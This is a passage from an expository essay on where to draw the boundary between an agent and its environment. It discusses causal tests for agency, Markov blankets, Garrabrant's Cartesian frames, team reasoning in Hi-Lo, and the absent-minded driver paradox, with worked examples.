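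The test excludes systems that produce a good result by accident. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe looks optimised for stopping water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. An existing thermostat is not an agent under this test, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat *together with its design process* is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, most policies produced by reinforcement learning do not adapt after training, but the training process does adapt.

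The answer still depends on which variables the model includes. If we leave out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes what it values for its own sake. If we keep the cheese but leave out the direction the mouse tries to go, its position becomes its decision, and the ice becomes part of how the agent acts. Kenton and colleagues call the choice of variables a frame, and conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to it.

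The paper also applies the test to a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model contains two agents: the actor, which aims for actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic, which aims for accurate predictions. A model with fewer variables contains a single agent that aims for reward. Both models are accurate, but a diagram that treats the critic as the only agent is wrong, because it implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

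Abel and colleagues overstate the role of variable choice when they write that conclusions about the source of an action rest "entirely" on it, because the choice determines which experiments to run but not how they turn out. Describing a rock with different variables won't make it adapt to wider pipes, although we could always describe a larger system that does adapt because it includes a plumber. Kenton and colleagues also restrict which variables can be chosen. For example, it must be clear how to measure and change each variable, and setting one must not logically rule out a value of another.

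The method merges a human and a robot into one agent if they share a goal, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error. It also detects adaptation only if the system can find out that the world has changed.

### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to find the boundary in the system itself, using an idea from statistics called a *Markov blanket*. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues explain it with a burglar alarm in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* (2022). A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house. Movement sets off the alarm, and a power surge can too. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, may phone the owner if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent.

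The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes the rest of the model irrelevant to predicting it. It consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and his tinnitus. If we know about both, learning that there was a burglar doesn't help us predict whether he will call.

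For movement, the blanket is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge belongs there even though it has no influence on movement. Suppose movement and a surge are independent, each has a 10% chance, and either is certain to set off the alarm. If the alarm rings, the chance of movement rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If we then learn there was a surge, the chance falls back to 10%, because the surge already explains the alarm.

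In 2013 Karl Friston used blankets to model the emergence of living things. He simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that attract, repel and chemically affect their close neighbours, and let them settle into a clump. He counted the eight most densely connected particles as the inside of an organism. He found their blanket and divided it into *sensory* particles, which outside particles affect, and *active* particles, the rest. On a plot, the blanket surrounds the inside like a cell membrane. Other researchers have since used blankets to argue about the boundaries of minds, species and the biosphere.

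Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this work mistakes a statistical tool for a physical boundary. Contour lines are similarly useful for describing a mountain, but they don't exist on the ground. They call the tool a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced it, and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". The simulation also relied on several choices by the modeller, such as treating eight particles as the inside and counting chemical influences but not mechanical forces. The blanket's ring shape is unsurprising, since particles affect only their close neighbours.

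Their main counterexample is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine make the patient's leg kick, and either a signal from the brain or a tap from a doctor's hammer can activate them. If we take the brain's signal as the inside of the agent, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which are its effect, and the hammer, which is another cause of that effect. The hammer then counts as part of the patient's boundary, for the same reason that the power surge is in the blanket of movement. The same problem arises if we take the spinal neurons as the inside, because the blanket then includes anything else that can move the leg, such as a kick from a passer-by.

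The boundary's position depends on how detailed the model is, and modellers choose the level of detail to suit their data and purposes. A defender could object that the model is too simple, because the hammer affects the neurons only by stretching a tendon. Adding the tendon to the model would remove the hammer from the blanket. But we can always add a more immediate cause, which moves the boundary closer to the chemicals at the last synapse.

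Some supporters of Friston's approach say that only blankets around systems that minimise *free energy*, roughly a measure of how badly a system predicts what it senses, mark the boundaries of living or thinking things. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this criterion includes too much, since researchers have described even the mechanical governor that regulates a steam engine in these terms. They argue that Pearl blankets are useful but don't settle where an agent ends, while Friston blankets need extra philosophical assumptions, and all the interesting conclusions may come from those assumptions.

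Responses differ over how far this criticism should go. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that inferring physical boundaries from a statistical tool is dangerous, but see a continuum between the two interpretations. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) holds that the criticism should go further, because even Friston blankets do not do what supporters of the theory want.

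It is plausible that boundaries lie on a continuum between features of the world and modelling choices. A mountain's tree line is less definite than a river, because it depends on how many trees we require for a forest, but it is more than a drawing aid like a contour line. Defenders can also argue that a general theory of agents need not supply a single boundary, and that a boundary is not arbitrary just because finding it takes extra assumptions. Both points are reasonable, but accepting them means giving up the most ambitious claim, that the mathematics alone would show where an agent ends.

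### Levels and experimental designs

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, look for the source of action inside the agent. If we trace an arm movement back through the muscles, motor neurons and motor cortex, we find no obvious point where the action began, so they look for its source in a relation between two levels of one system. The higher level contains states such as beliefs and desires, and the lower level contains physical quantities such as neural activity. A change at the higher level sets a new target, and feedback then moves the lower level towards it, much as turning the dial on a thermostat changes the temperature of a room.

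Philosophers usually assume that the higher level cannot change unless the lower level does, which makes it hard to see how the higher level could cause anything. Ohmura and colleagues reply that a system can combine several higher-level descriptions in different ways, and that the sequence of combinations can follow its own laws. They criticise tests like the one in *Discovering Agents* because predicting behaviour from outside does not explain what produces it, and because the result may depend on the kind of agency the observer has in mind.

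Their criticism has some merit, but the alternative still leaves choices to the modeller. Ohmura and colleagues mention the worry that if an outside agent has to define a system's boundary, we need another agent to define that agent's boundary, and so on. They set this aside and assume that we can already distinguish the system from its environment. The modeller also has to decide what belongs to each level. Something physical presumably stores the sequence of combinations, and if we count that store as part of the lower level, it is unclear whether the sequence is still independent of that level.

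LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, instead treat the boundary as part of the specification of an experiment, like the timescale. They study rows of simulated cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. They label one block of cells the agent and the rest the environment, flip a single cell, and compare what happens with an otherwise identical run. X measures how much flips inside the agent affect the environment, and Y how much flips in the environment affect the agent. The direction of influence is then

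α = (X − Y) / (X + Y)

If X is 0.3 and Y is 0.1, α is 0.5, so most of the influence runs outwards. Swapping the labels "agent" and "environment" changes α to −0.5, so only the sign of the imbalance depends on which side we call the agent. But moving the boundary to different cells can change X and Y themselves. LuValle and colleagues suggest that a future test for whether something is a distinct individual could measure how well the results hold across all plausible boundaries.

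### Real separations of different strengths

Many of these arguments show that several boundaries are possible, but some boundaries are better than others because physical separations are real and some are much stronger than others. Someone across the room can read a laptop's screen but cannot detect the voltages in its transistors. Almost everything inside the laptop affects her only through the screen, so a boundary around the case has few inputs and outputs. If we drew the boundary through the middle of the processor, an enormous number of signals would cross it every second, and we would need to track them all to predict what either half would do.

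Strong separations also help to explain why moving a boundary slightly often makes little difference. We could draw the boundary between a person and her environment at the surface of her eye, at her retina or at her optic nerve. All three carry similar information about a distant tree, so the choice has little effect on a model of how she walks towards it, though it matters more in a model of her taking an eye test.

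This seems to be the best objection to calling boundaries arbitrary. Experiments like those of LuValle and colleagues can make it precise by measuring how much influence crosses each boundary. But the strength of a separation depends on what might cross it and how long we wait. Skin keeps out most bacteria but lets heat through. A closed door blocks a draught, but the room will still reach the temperature of the corridor by morning.

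A strong separation from its environment doesn't make something an agent, either. A stone in a sealed box is better insulated from the world than any animal, because animals need to eat and sense their surroundings. LuValle and colleagues construct pairs of controllers with identical patterns of influence across their boundaries, but one controller in each pair succeeds at its task and the other fails. So we also need something like Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts to what its actions achieve.

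Separation can also conflict with other reasonable ways of drawing the line. Sutton and Barto's rule puts the walker's muscles outside her, because she can't change them arbitrarily. Physical separation puts them inside, because her skin divides her from the weather much more sharply than anything divides her brain from her arm. Sutton and Barto's boundary is better for working out what she would have to learn in order to carry an umbrella, while the boundary at her skin is better for working out whether she will get wet.

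The choice of boundary therefore depends on the question, but for a given question, we can use the facts to show that some boundaries are worse than others. To predict whether the person in the dark room will find the door, we should include the stick in the agent, because she touches the furniture with its tip. But we have to treat the stick as separate from her hand if we want to predict whether she will drop it.

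## Can one formalism compare different ways of dividing agent from environment?

Whether to draw the boundary at the walker's skin or at her brain depends on the question. To compare the two boundaries, we need a notation that can express both, so that we can check which claims carry over from one to the other. Scott Garrabrant proposed one in a series of posts in 2020, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents its core for philosophers.

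A *Cartesian frame* over a set of worlds W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that maps each pair (a, e) to a world a · e in W. If A and E are finite, we can write the frame as a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and worlds in the cells.

A Cartesian frame looks like Savage's table, but its set A contains only options the agent really has, so the agent doesn't have to rank impossible acts. The set of worlds comes first, and each frame is one way to organise it into agent and environment, so the same worlds can have many frames. Mathematicians had already studied these matrices as Chu spaces, and the main novelty is using them to think about agents.

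### A driver and her roads

In the paper's main example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway. Each world is a number for how much she likes the result. The seaside road is slow in the rain and has a good view only in the sun, while the highway is always fast.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather. Her new frame has a third row:

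| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A *morphism* relates two frames over the same worlds. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions. One of them, g, translates each option of C's agent into an option of D's agent. The other, h, runs the opposite way and translates each option of D's environment into an option of C's environment. They must satisfy

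a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. Here a and f belong to different frames, so we can combine them only by translating one of them. The condition requires both translations to lead to the same world.

For the driver, let g send each of the two old roads to itself in the new frame, and let h send each kind of weather to itself. This is a morphism because all six pairs of road and weather give the same value in both frames. The seaside road gives 1, 5 and 7, and the highway always gives 5. There is no morphism from the new frame back to the old one, because g would have to send the country road to a row that gives 6, and the old frame contains no 6.

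A morphism from C to D does not always mean that D's agent can do everything C's agent can. In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the posts, Rohin Shah says that such a morphism means C's agent is "weaker" in a sense, but he warns of caveats. To see one, suppose that another driver can take only the highway. There is a morphism from the two-road frame to the highway-only frame, in which g sends both roads to the highway and h sends every kind of weather to cloud. The condition holds because both roads are worth 5 when it is cloudy. But the driver with two roads is clearly not weaker than the driver with one. The morphism ignores rain and sun, where the two roads differ.

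### Duplicates, duals and coarser worlds

A modeller might list "highway, left lane" and "highway, right lane" as separate options, which would give two identical rows of 5s. Garrabrant and colleagues delete duplicate rows and columns, and treat two frames as equivalent if the remaining matrices are the same apart from their labels. Listing the same option more than once therefore produces an equivalent frame.

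Swapping the rows and columns of a frame gives its *dual*, in which the agent and the environment switch roles. The dual of the driver's frame has the weather as its agent and the driver as its environment, though this doesn't imply that the weather makes decisions. The dual is more natural when there is a person on each side. For example, if only the acts of the cook and the shopkeeper who sold the egg matter, the cook's frame is the dual of the shopkeeper's.

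We can also describe the worlds themselves in more or less detail. Suppose someone can ask for chocolate or not, and the shop may have only oranges, only apples, or one of these with chocolate:

| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges, chocolate | Apples, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

If she values either fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3, we can replace each world with its value. Her rows become 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2, 2, 2, 2. The columns for oranges and apples are now duplicates, so we can simplify the frame to two columns, depending on whether there is chocolate:

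| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Applying any function p from a detailed set of worlds W to a coarser set V to every cell of a frame over W gives a frame over V. Going back is harder, since p can map several worlds in W to the same element of V. For example, a 2 could be an apple or an orange. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this by adding the missing detail to the environment's options. They hope these tools will help with Savage's small-worlds problem. But whether the best act in a coarse description is still the best in a finer one usually depends on probabilities, which the frames don't contain.

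### Departments and commitments

The most useful definition is of a *subagent*. The agent of C is a subagent of the agent of D if there is a third frame, Z, whose worlds are the options of D's agent, and plugging Z into D gives a frame equivalent to C. In other words, the subagent plays a game whose result is what the larger agent does, and other players may also influence that result.

Suppose a firm chooses a price and an advertising budget, and its profit in millions also depends on demand:

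| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| High price, small budget | 6 | 4 |
| High price, large budget | 8 | 1 |
| Low price, small budget | 3 | 3 |
| Low price, large budget | 7 | 5 |

If the sales department sets the price and the finance department sets the budget, Z is a two-by-two matrix. Sales chooses the row, finance chooses the column, and the cells are the firm's four options. Plugging Z into the firm's frame gives the frame of the sales department, whose environment includes both finance and demand:

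| | Small, strong | Small, weak | Large, strong | Large, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Low price | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Both tables contain the same eight results, and only the boundary has moved.

The definition also covers a single agent who makes a commitment. If the driver promises not to take the country road, she becomes a subagent of the driver she was before. Here Z has two rows, seaside and highway, and only one column, because nobody else affects which road she takes. Garrabrant's *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* calls agents who have made commitments *additive* subagents and members of a team *multiplicative* subagents. An additive subagent has fewer options, while a multiplicative subagent has less refined options, because each one leaves part of the team's behaviour open.

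Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these two kinds are enough to build every subagent. The larger agent first gives up some of its options, and then other players take over part of the choice among the rest. For example, a firm might promise never to sell abroad and then leave its home prices to the sales department.

They also prove that C's agent is a subagent of D's agent exactly when, for every option e of C's environment, some morphism from C to D translates an option of D's environment into e. By this test, the misleading morphism to the highway-only frame does not make the driver with two roads a subagent of the driver with one. Every morphism from the two-road frame to the highway-only frame has to send all weather to cloud, so none translates any weather into rain or sun. The driver with one road is, however, a subagent of the driver with two.

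### What an agent can control and observe

Ordinary models specify an agent's inputs and outputs at the start. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) derives something similar from the matrix, using an umbrella decision like our walker's:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, no rain |
| Leave the umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, no rain |

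A property of the world corresponds to the set of worlds that have it. The walker can *ensure* a property if some row contains only worlds that have it, and she can *prevent* it if some row contains only worlds that lack it. She *controls* the property if she can do both.

She controls whether she has the umbrella. She can ensure that she stays dry by taking the umbrella, but she can't prevent herself from staying dry, because it may not rain. She can neither ensure nor prevent rain. Under these definitions, it matters less whether her output is a twitch of the arm or the carrying of an umbrella. If she can ensure the twitch, she can also ensure whatever follows from it in every world of the model.

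Observation is about which conditional plans she has. She can *observe* a property if, for any two of her options a and b, she also has an option that leads to the same world as a whenever the property holds and to the same world as b whenever it doesn't. The walker above can't observe rain, because she has no option that amounts to "take the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it". If she can look out of the window first, she has two more rows:

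| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, no rain |
| Take it only if it doesn't rain | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, no rain |

Now she can observe rain. She also controls something new, which is whether her having the umbrella matches the weather.

Garrabrant proves that, as long as the environment has at least one option, no agent can both control and observe the same property. To observe whether she has the umbrella, the walker would need an option that has the same result as leaving it if she has it, and the same result as taking it if she doesn't. This is contradictory, because if she chose that option on a rainy day and had the umbrella, it would follow that she didn't have it, and if she didn't have it, it would follow that she did.

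To "observe" something here means being able to make one's choice depend on it, not learning about it, so the extreme cases can sound odd. A bystander with only one option can observe everything, because any conditional plan comes down to that option. An agent who chooses every detail of the world can observe only what is true in all the worlds or none of them.

A more serious problem is that the definitions are all-or-nothing. Garrabrant adds a column in which a meteor hits the earth before the walker is born, and the walker then controls nothing. She can still ensure that either she has an umbrella or a meteor hits, but she can't prevent this, because a meteor would make it true. The same happens however unlikely the meteor is. An operation called *assuming* removes the column and restores her control, but the modeller has to decide which possibilities are remote enough to remove.

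### Moving the boundary

*Externalising* moves a choice from the agent into the environment, as when we went from the firm to its sales department. This can change what the agent controls. The firm controls whether it makes at least 5 million, because it can ensure this with a low price and a large budget, and prevent it with a low price and a small budget. Neither department alone can ensure or prevent it.

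The same operation works within one person. In Shah's example, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalise her first decision, we are left with a subagent that picks a recipe or a restaurant to suit the decision already made.

*Internalising* moves part of the environment into the agent, but it doesn't always undo externalising. Externalising the rain in the walker's frame does nothing, because the rain is already outside her. Internalising the rain then produces an agent that chooses the weather, which is mathematically possible although no such agent exists.

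This failure to return to the starting point gives a second test for observation. As the Alignment Newsletter explains, an agent observes a property exactly when internalising the property and then externalising it gives back an equivalent frame. The walker who can't see the weather has two options. Internalising rain gives an agent that can pick any of the four worlds. When we externalise rain again, the agent can make one umbrella decision for rain and another for no rain, so it has four options instead of two. This is the frame of the walker who looks out of the window. If we had started with her frame, we would have got it back.

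Whether an agent observes something therefore depends on where we put the boundary. Suppose Alice plays white against Bob in chess, and her frame covers the whole game, so each of her options is a complete strategy. She can't observe Bob's first move in this frame, because her own first move can't depend on it. If we externalise her first move, the agent that remains makes only her later moves and can observe Bob's first one. Garrabrant uses a sequence of such frames to represent time, with Alice controlling less and observing more as the game goes on.

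What an agent can observe also depends on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose they record whether the walker looked out of the window. She can take the umbrella without looking or leave it without looking. To observe rain, by the definition, she would also need an option that leads to the first result if it rains and the second if it's dry. She has no such option, because she would have to look, and that would change both worlds. If the worlds don't record whether she looked, she can observe rain. It seems wrong that recording a harmless glance should stop her from observing rain, so the definition captures something narrower than what we usually mean by observation. What she can ensure is less sensitive to detail. If we can state a property in both the detailed and the coarse description, she can ensure it in one exactly when she can ensure it in the other.

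### Merging agents

Frames can also describe what two agents could do if they became one. The list *cartesian frames definitions*, compiled from the posts, gives two main ways to combine frames. In the *sum* of two frames, the new agent can choose any option that either agent had. In the *tensor*, it chooses one option from each agent, as a team would.

Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, claimed that a sum controls exactly the properties that at least one of its parts controls. Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample. The claim can fail when the parts are committed to different outcomes. For example, a walker who has vowed to take her umbrella doesn't control whether she has it, and neither does one who has vowed to leave it at home. Their sum, an agent who can choose which of the two walkers to be, does control whether she has it.

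Teams raise a different difficulty. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the worlds record only whether anyone pressed it. In Alice's frame, the environment can press the button too:

| | Environment presses | Environment doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice doesn't | pressed | not pressed |

Bob's frame is the same. If nobody else is around, the two of them together control the button. But we can't tell this from their frames, because the environment that presses it in Alice's frame could be Bob or some third person. The tensor allows for both possibilities, so it gives the team an environment with two options, one where nobody else presses the button and one where somebody does. The team can therefore ensure that the button is pressed, but can't prevent it.

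The ambiguity would disappear if the worlds recorded who pressed the button. Garrabrant's *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* instead defines versions of the sum and tensor operations that can delete spurious environments. The modeller still has to know which environments are spurious, and the two frames don't contain that information.

### Free choice and a clean cut

We can write down a frame for almost anything. Shah gives a deliberately unnatural example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets may or may not melt. We can use the formalism to compare boundaries, but not to determine which of them surround agents. That requires a separate criterion, such as Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change.

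Each frame also assumes that the agent can freely choose any of its options. Shah points out that we therefore can't apply frames directly to deterministic physical laws. Frames describe a decision from the agent's point of view, once we have chosen to treat something as making that decision.

We can draw the boundary between agent and environment in many places, but in each frame, every option of the agent must combine with every option of the environment to give a world. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, nobody ever takes both boxes and finds the opaque box full. But if the environment's options are "full" and "empty", the frame must still include a world for that combination.

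The core theory contains neither probabilities nor values. The numbers in the driver's frame are only labels for worlds, so replacing every 6 with 600 would leave all the morphisms and subagents the same. The country road is better than the highway in all weathers, but the definitions don't capture this. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities over environments to future work, and expect utilities to be easier to add. They hope to use merged frames to study whether rational people can form an irrational group, judging the group and its members by the same standard. If that standard is maximising expected utility, they will need to add both probabilities and utilities first.

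### Later work

Garrabrant's next project, *finite factored sets*, starts from a finite set of possibilities rather than an agent, and splits that set into independent factors. For example, the walker's four worlds split into whether she has the umbrella and whether it rains. The AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces the project with a chess problem in which a player's move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, which depends on the move. The aim is to model such dependencies without taking belief or agency as basic.

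Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* later distinguishes two ways of separating an agent from its environment. We can sort objects, such as atoms, into those inside the agent and those outside it, or we can factor the possible states of the world into the agent's states and the environment's. Whenever we can sort the objects, we can factor the states to match, but not every factorization corresponds to a way of sorting objects. This matters for things like memes and algorithms, which don't consist of any particular set of atoms.

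The post also lets the agent and the environment share a boundary layer. For example, in a row of three switches, the agent could consist of the left and middle switches and the environment of the middle and right ones. The agent and the environment each have four states, but only 8 of the 16 combinations are possible, because their states must match on the middle switch. Once the middle switch is fixed, the other two can vary independently. This resembles a Markov blanket, except that it concerns which combinations are possible, not how probable they are.

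Andrew Critch, whose work on boundaries prompted the post, replied that "boundary" should also cover divisions that don't follow physical objects, such as social boundaries. Garrabrant agreed to use the word for both. More importantly, Garrabrant had hoped that finite factored sets would reveal one true way to factor the world, but in the post doubts that there is one. We may have to reason with several frames that no single finer division can combine. If so, a modeller can't settle every dispute about a boundary by adding more detail.

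*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) also uses the original frames. It gives the matrix one dimension for each agent, so that three agents choose a cell in a cube, in order to represent a language model that simulates several characters at once.

Abel and colleagues say that a natural next step is to define their reference frames with mathematical precision. Cartesian frames already provide part of this definition, since they give exact relations between different agent-environment boundaries. But Abel and colleagues' reference frames also include a standard for what counts as having a goal, and nothing in a Cartesian frame's matrix of options could serve as that standard.

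## Is the decision maker a person, a group or a single moment?

The agent in a Cartesian frame can be a firm or its sales department, but the frame doesn't determine which of them should make the decision. Often this choice matters little, because someone who plans ahead and someone who decides at each step will do the same things. It matters a great deal in a simple two-person game, the absent-minded driver problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem.

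### Two people and an obvious answer

In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without communicating:

| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Choose High | 2 each | 0 each |
| Choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's choice is best for her given what the other does. Both players choosing High is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low. Gold explains in *Team Reasoning* that standard game theory can't recommend High, even though High seems the obvious choice. Each player should choose whatever she expects the other to choose, but the theory gives her no reason to expect High rather than Low, because the other player faces the same question about her.

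She might reply that she has no idea what the other player will do, so she will treat that player's choice as a coin toss. High is then worth 1 to her and Low is worth 0.5. More generally, High is better whenever the chance that the other player chooses High is above one third. This gives the right answer, but the reason is doubtful, because a player who is as rational as she is and reasons in the same way will certainly choose High.

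Caring about each other doesn't help the players in Hi-Lo either. If both want the largest total, the matching outcomes are worth 4 and 2 to each of them, and both are still equilibria. Wanting the largest total does change what players should do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gold's version, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while someone who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other player does, a selfish player does better by defecting. A player who wants the largest total does better by cooperating, which gives a total of 6 instead of 4 if the other cooperates and 4 instead of 2 if the other defects. Changing what the players want can therefore explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can't explain why players choose High in Hi-Lo.

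Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately proposed changing who makes the decision instead. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, contrast the question "What should I do?" with "What should we do?" In *team reasoning*, each player looks for the combination of choices best for the group and then does her part in it. *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) sets out this reasoning as explicit steps from premises to a conclusion. In Hi-Lo, the premises are that both players see themselves as a team, that both choosing High is best for the team, and that all of this is common knowledge. Each player can then conclude that she should choose High without predicting what the other will do.

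### Who decides that there is a team?

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how people come to see themselves as a team. Bacharach treats it as a psychological process that the situation can encourage or discourage. The chance to do better together encourages it in both games, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the temptation to double-cross the other player discourages it. Sugden treats it as a choice, and thinks a player needs some assurance that the others have made it too. Neither thinks a player can choose to join a team because this would serve her goals, since every goal already belongs to an agent, either a person or a team.

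The philosopher Susan Hurley held that people should act as whichever unit best achieves their goals. Gold objects that this view either gives the individual's goals priority without explaining why, or relies on moral goals that belong to no one in particular. The objection hardly matters in Hi-Lo, where the individual and the team rank the outcomes the same way, but it does matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the individual most prefers to defect while the other cooperates.

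A modeller who makes the team the agent also has to specify what the team wants. If we change the Prisoner's Dilemma so that a lone defector gets 7 instead of 4, a team that maximises its members' average payoff will have one member cooperate and the other defect, because their payoffs then total 7, compared with 6 if both cooperate. Sugden sees team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, which rules this out because the cooperator gets 0 when she could guarantee herself at least 1 by defecting.

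Other theories also recommend High. Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and their colleagues suggest that people work out what they would agree to if they could bargain, then do that without bargaining. David Gauthier argues that a theory of rational choice should give all the players a single set of directions whose result is efficient and fair. According to Gold, Gauthier concedes that he has not yet shown that practical rationality requires this.

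We therefore can't tell whether a team made the decision just by seeing two people choose High. Gold and Sugden find a similar problem in attempts to define joint action by the participants' intentions. Suppose two people regularly meet over some food, and one always demands all of it while the other always backs down to avoid a fight. Each is responding correctly to what the other will do, and an early analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller seems to count this as a shared intention. Gold and Sugden argue that whether an action is joint depends on the reasoning that led to it.

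A single person can face Hi-Lo too. Suppose a woman hides a spare key on Monday, knowing that by Friday she will have forgotten where she put it and will have time to look in only one place. Finding it is worth 2 if she used the dry cupboard and 1 if she used the damp shed. If she plans both choices together, she will use the cupboard. But if we treat her on Monday and her on Friday as separate players, hiding the key in the shed and looking there is also an equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that an equilibrium between one person's separate selves can be arbitrarily worse than that person's best plan. In this example, the shed would still be an equilibrium if the cupboard were worth a million.

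### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The highway has two exits that look the same. The first leads to a dangerous area (worth 0) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (worth 1). When he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

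He can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second. A plan to leave always takes him to the dangerous area, and a plan to continue always takes him to the motel. But he can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero when p = 2/3. His best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

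Now suppose he follows this plan and reaches an exit. He gets to the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so the chance that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If it is the first, continuing with probability p from now on is worth 4p − 3p². If it is the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Altogether, that makes

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. His tastes haven't changed, and he always knew he would reach an exit, yet he now seems to have a reason to change his plan.

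If he acts on this reasoning at every exit, his trips will be worth only 1 on average instead of 4/3. His estimate of where he is will also be out of date, because when a driver continues with probability 1/3, 75% of the exits he reaches are first exits. The only plan he wouldn't change after recalculating in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

### Can he change what he does at the other exit?

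Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. The recalculation assumes that the driver can choose a new p for both exits, but at one exit he can decide only what to do there. If he takes his behaviour at the other exit as fixed at p = 2/3, his options are worth

Leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

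His options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. A companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, gives the general result that whatever is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal when it is time to act.

This reply treats the driver as two agents with the same interests, one at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a similar idea from 1957, when the mathematician John Isbell described a forgetful decision maker as an organisation whose members follow shared instructions at different times. Itzhak Gilboa argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that modellers should always set up such problems so that no agent faces the same choice twice on one journey. For the driver, this means a game between two agents, one of whom is randomly chosen to reach the first exit. But in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point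 out that this game has an extra equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which is more than any forgetful driver can achieve.

Aumann and colleagues' test also rules out both plans if the driver can't choose at random. If he plans to continue, he has an even chance of being at the second exit, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he plans to leave, he must be at the first exit, so continuing would get him home. Yet continuing is the better plan to make at the bar.

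Holding the other choice fixed is also odd. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who changes his mind at one exit should not take this as evidence of what he will do at an identical one. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, agree that if there is one rational choice, the same person should make it at both exits. They let both choices change together, along with the chance of being at the first exit. The value at an exit is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53.

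An example with 900 trips and p = 2/3 shows what this formula measures. On average, 300 trips end in the dangerous area, 200 at home and 400 at the motel. The total payoff is 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. But the driver reaches an exit 1,500 times, and the average payoff per visit is 1.6, because the 600 trips that get past the first exit count twice. Changing p to 0.53 raises the average per visit to 1.67 but lowers the average per trip to 1.28.

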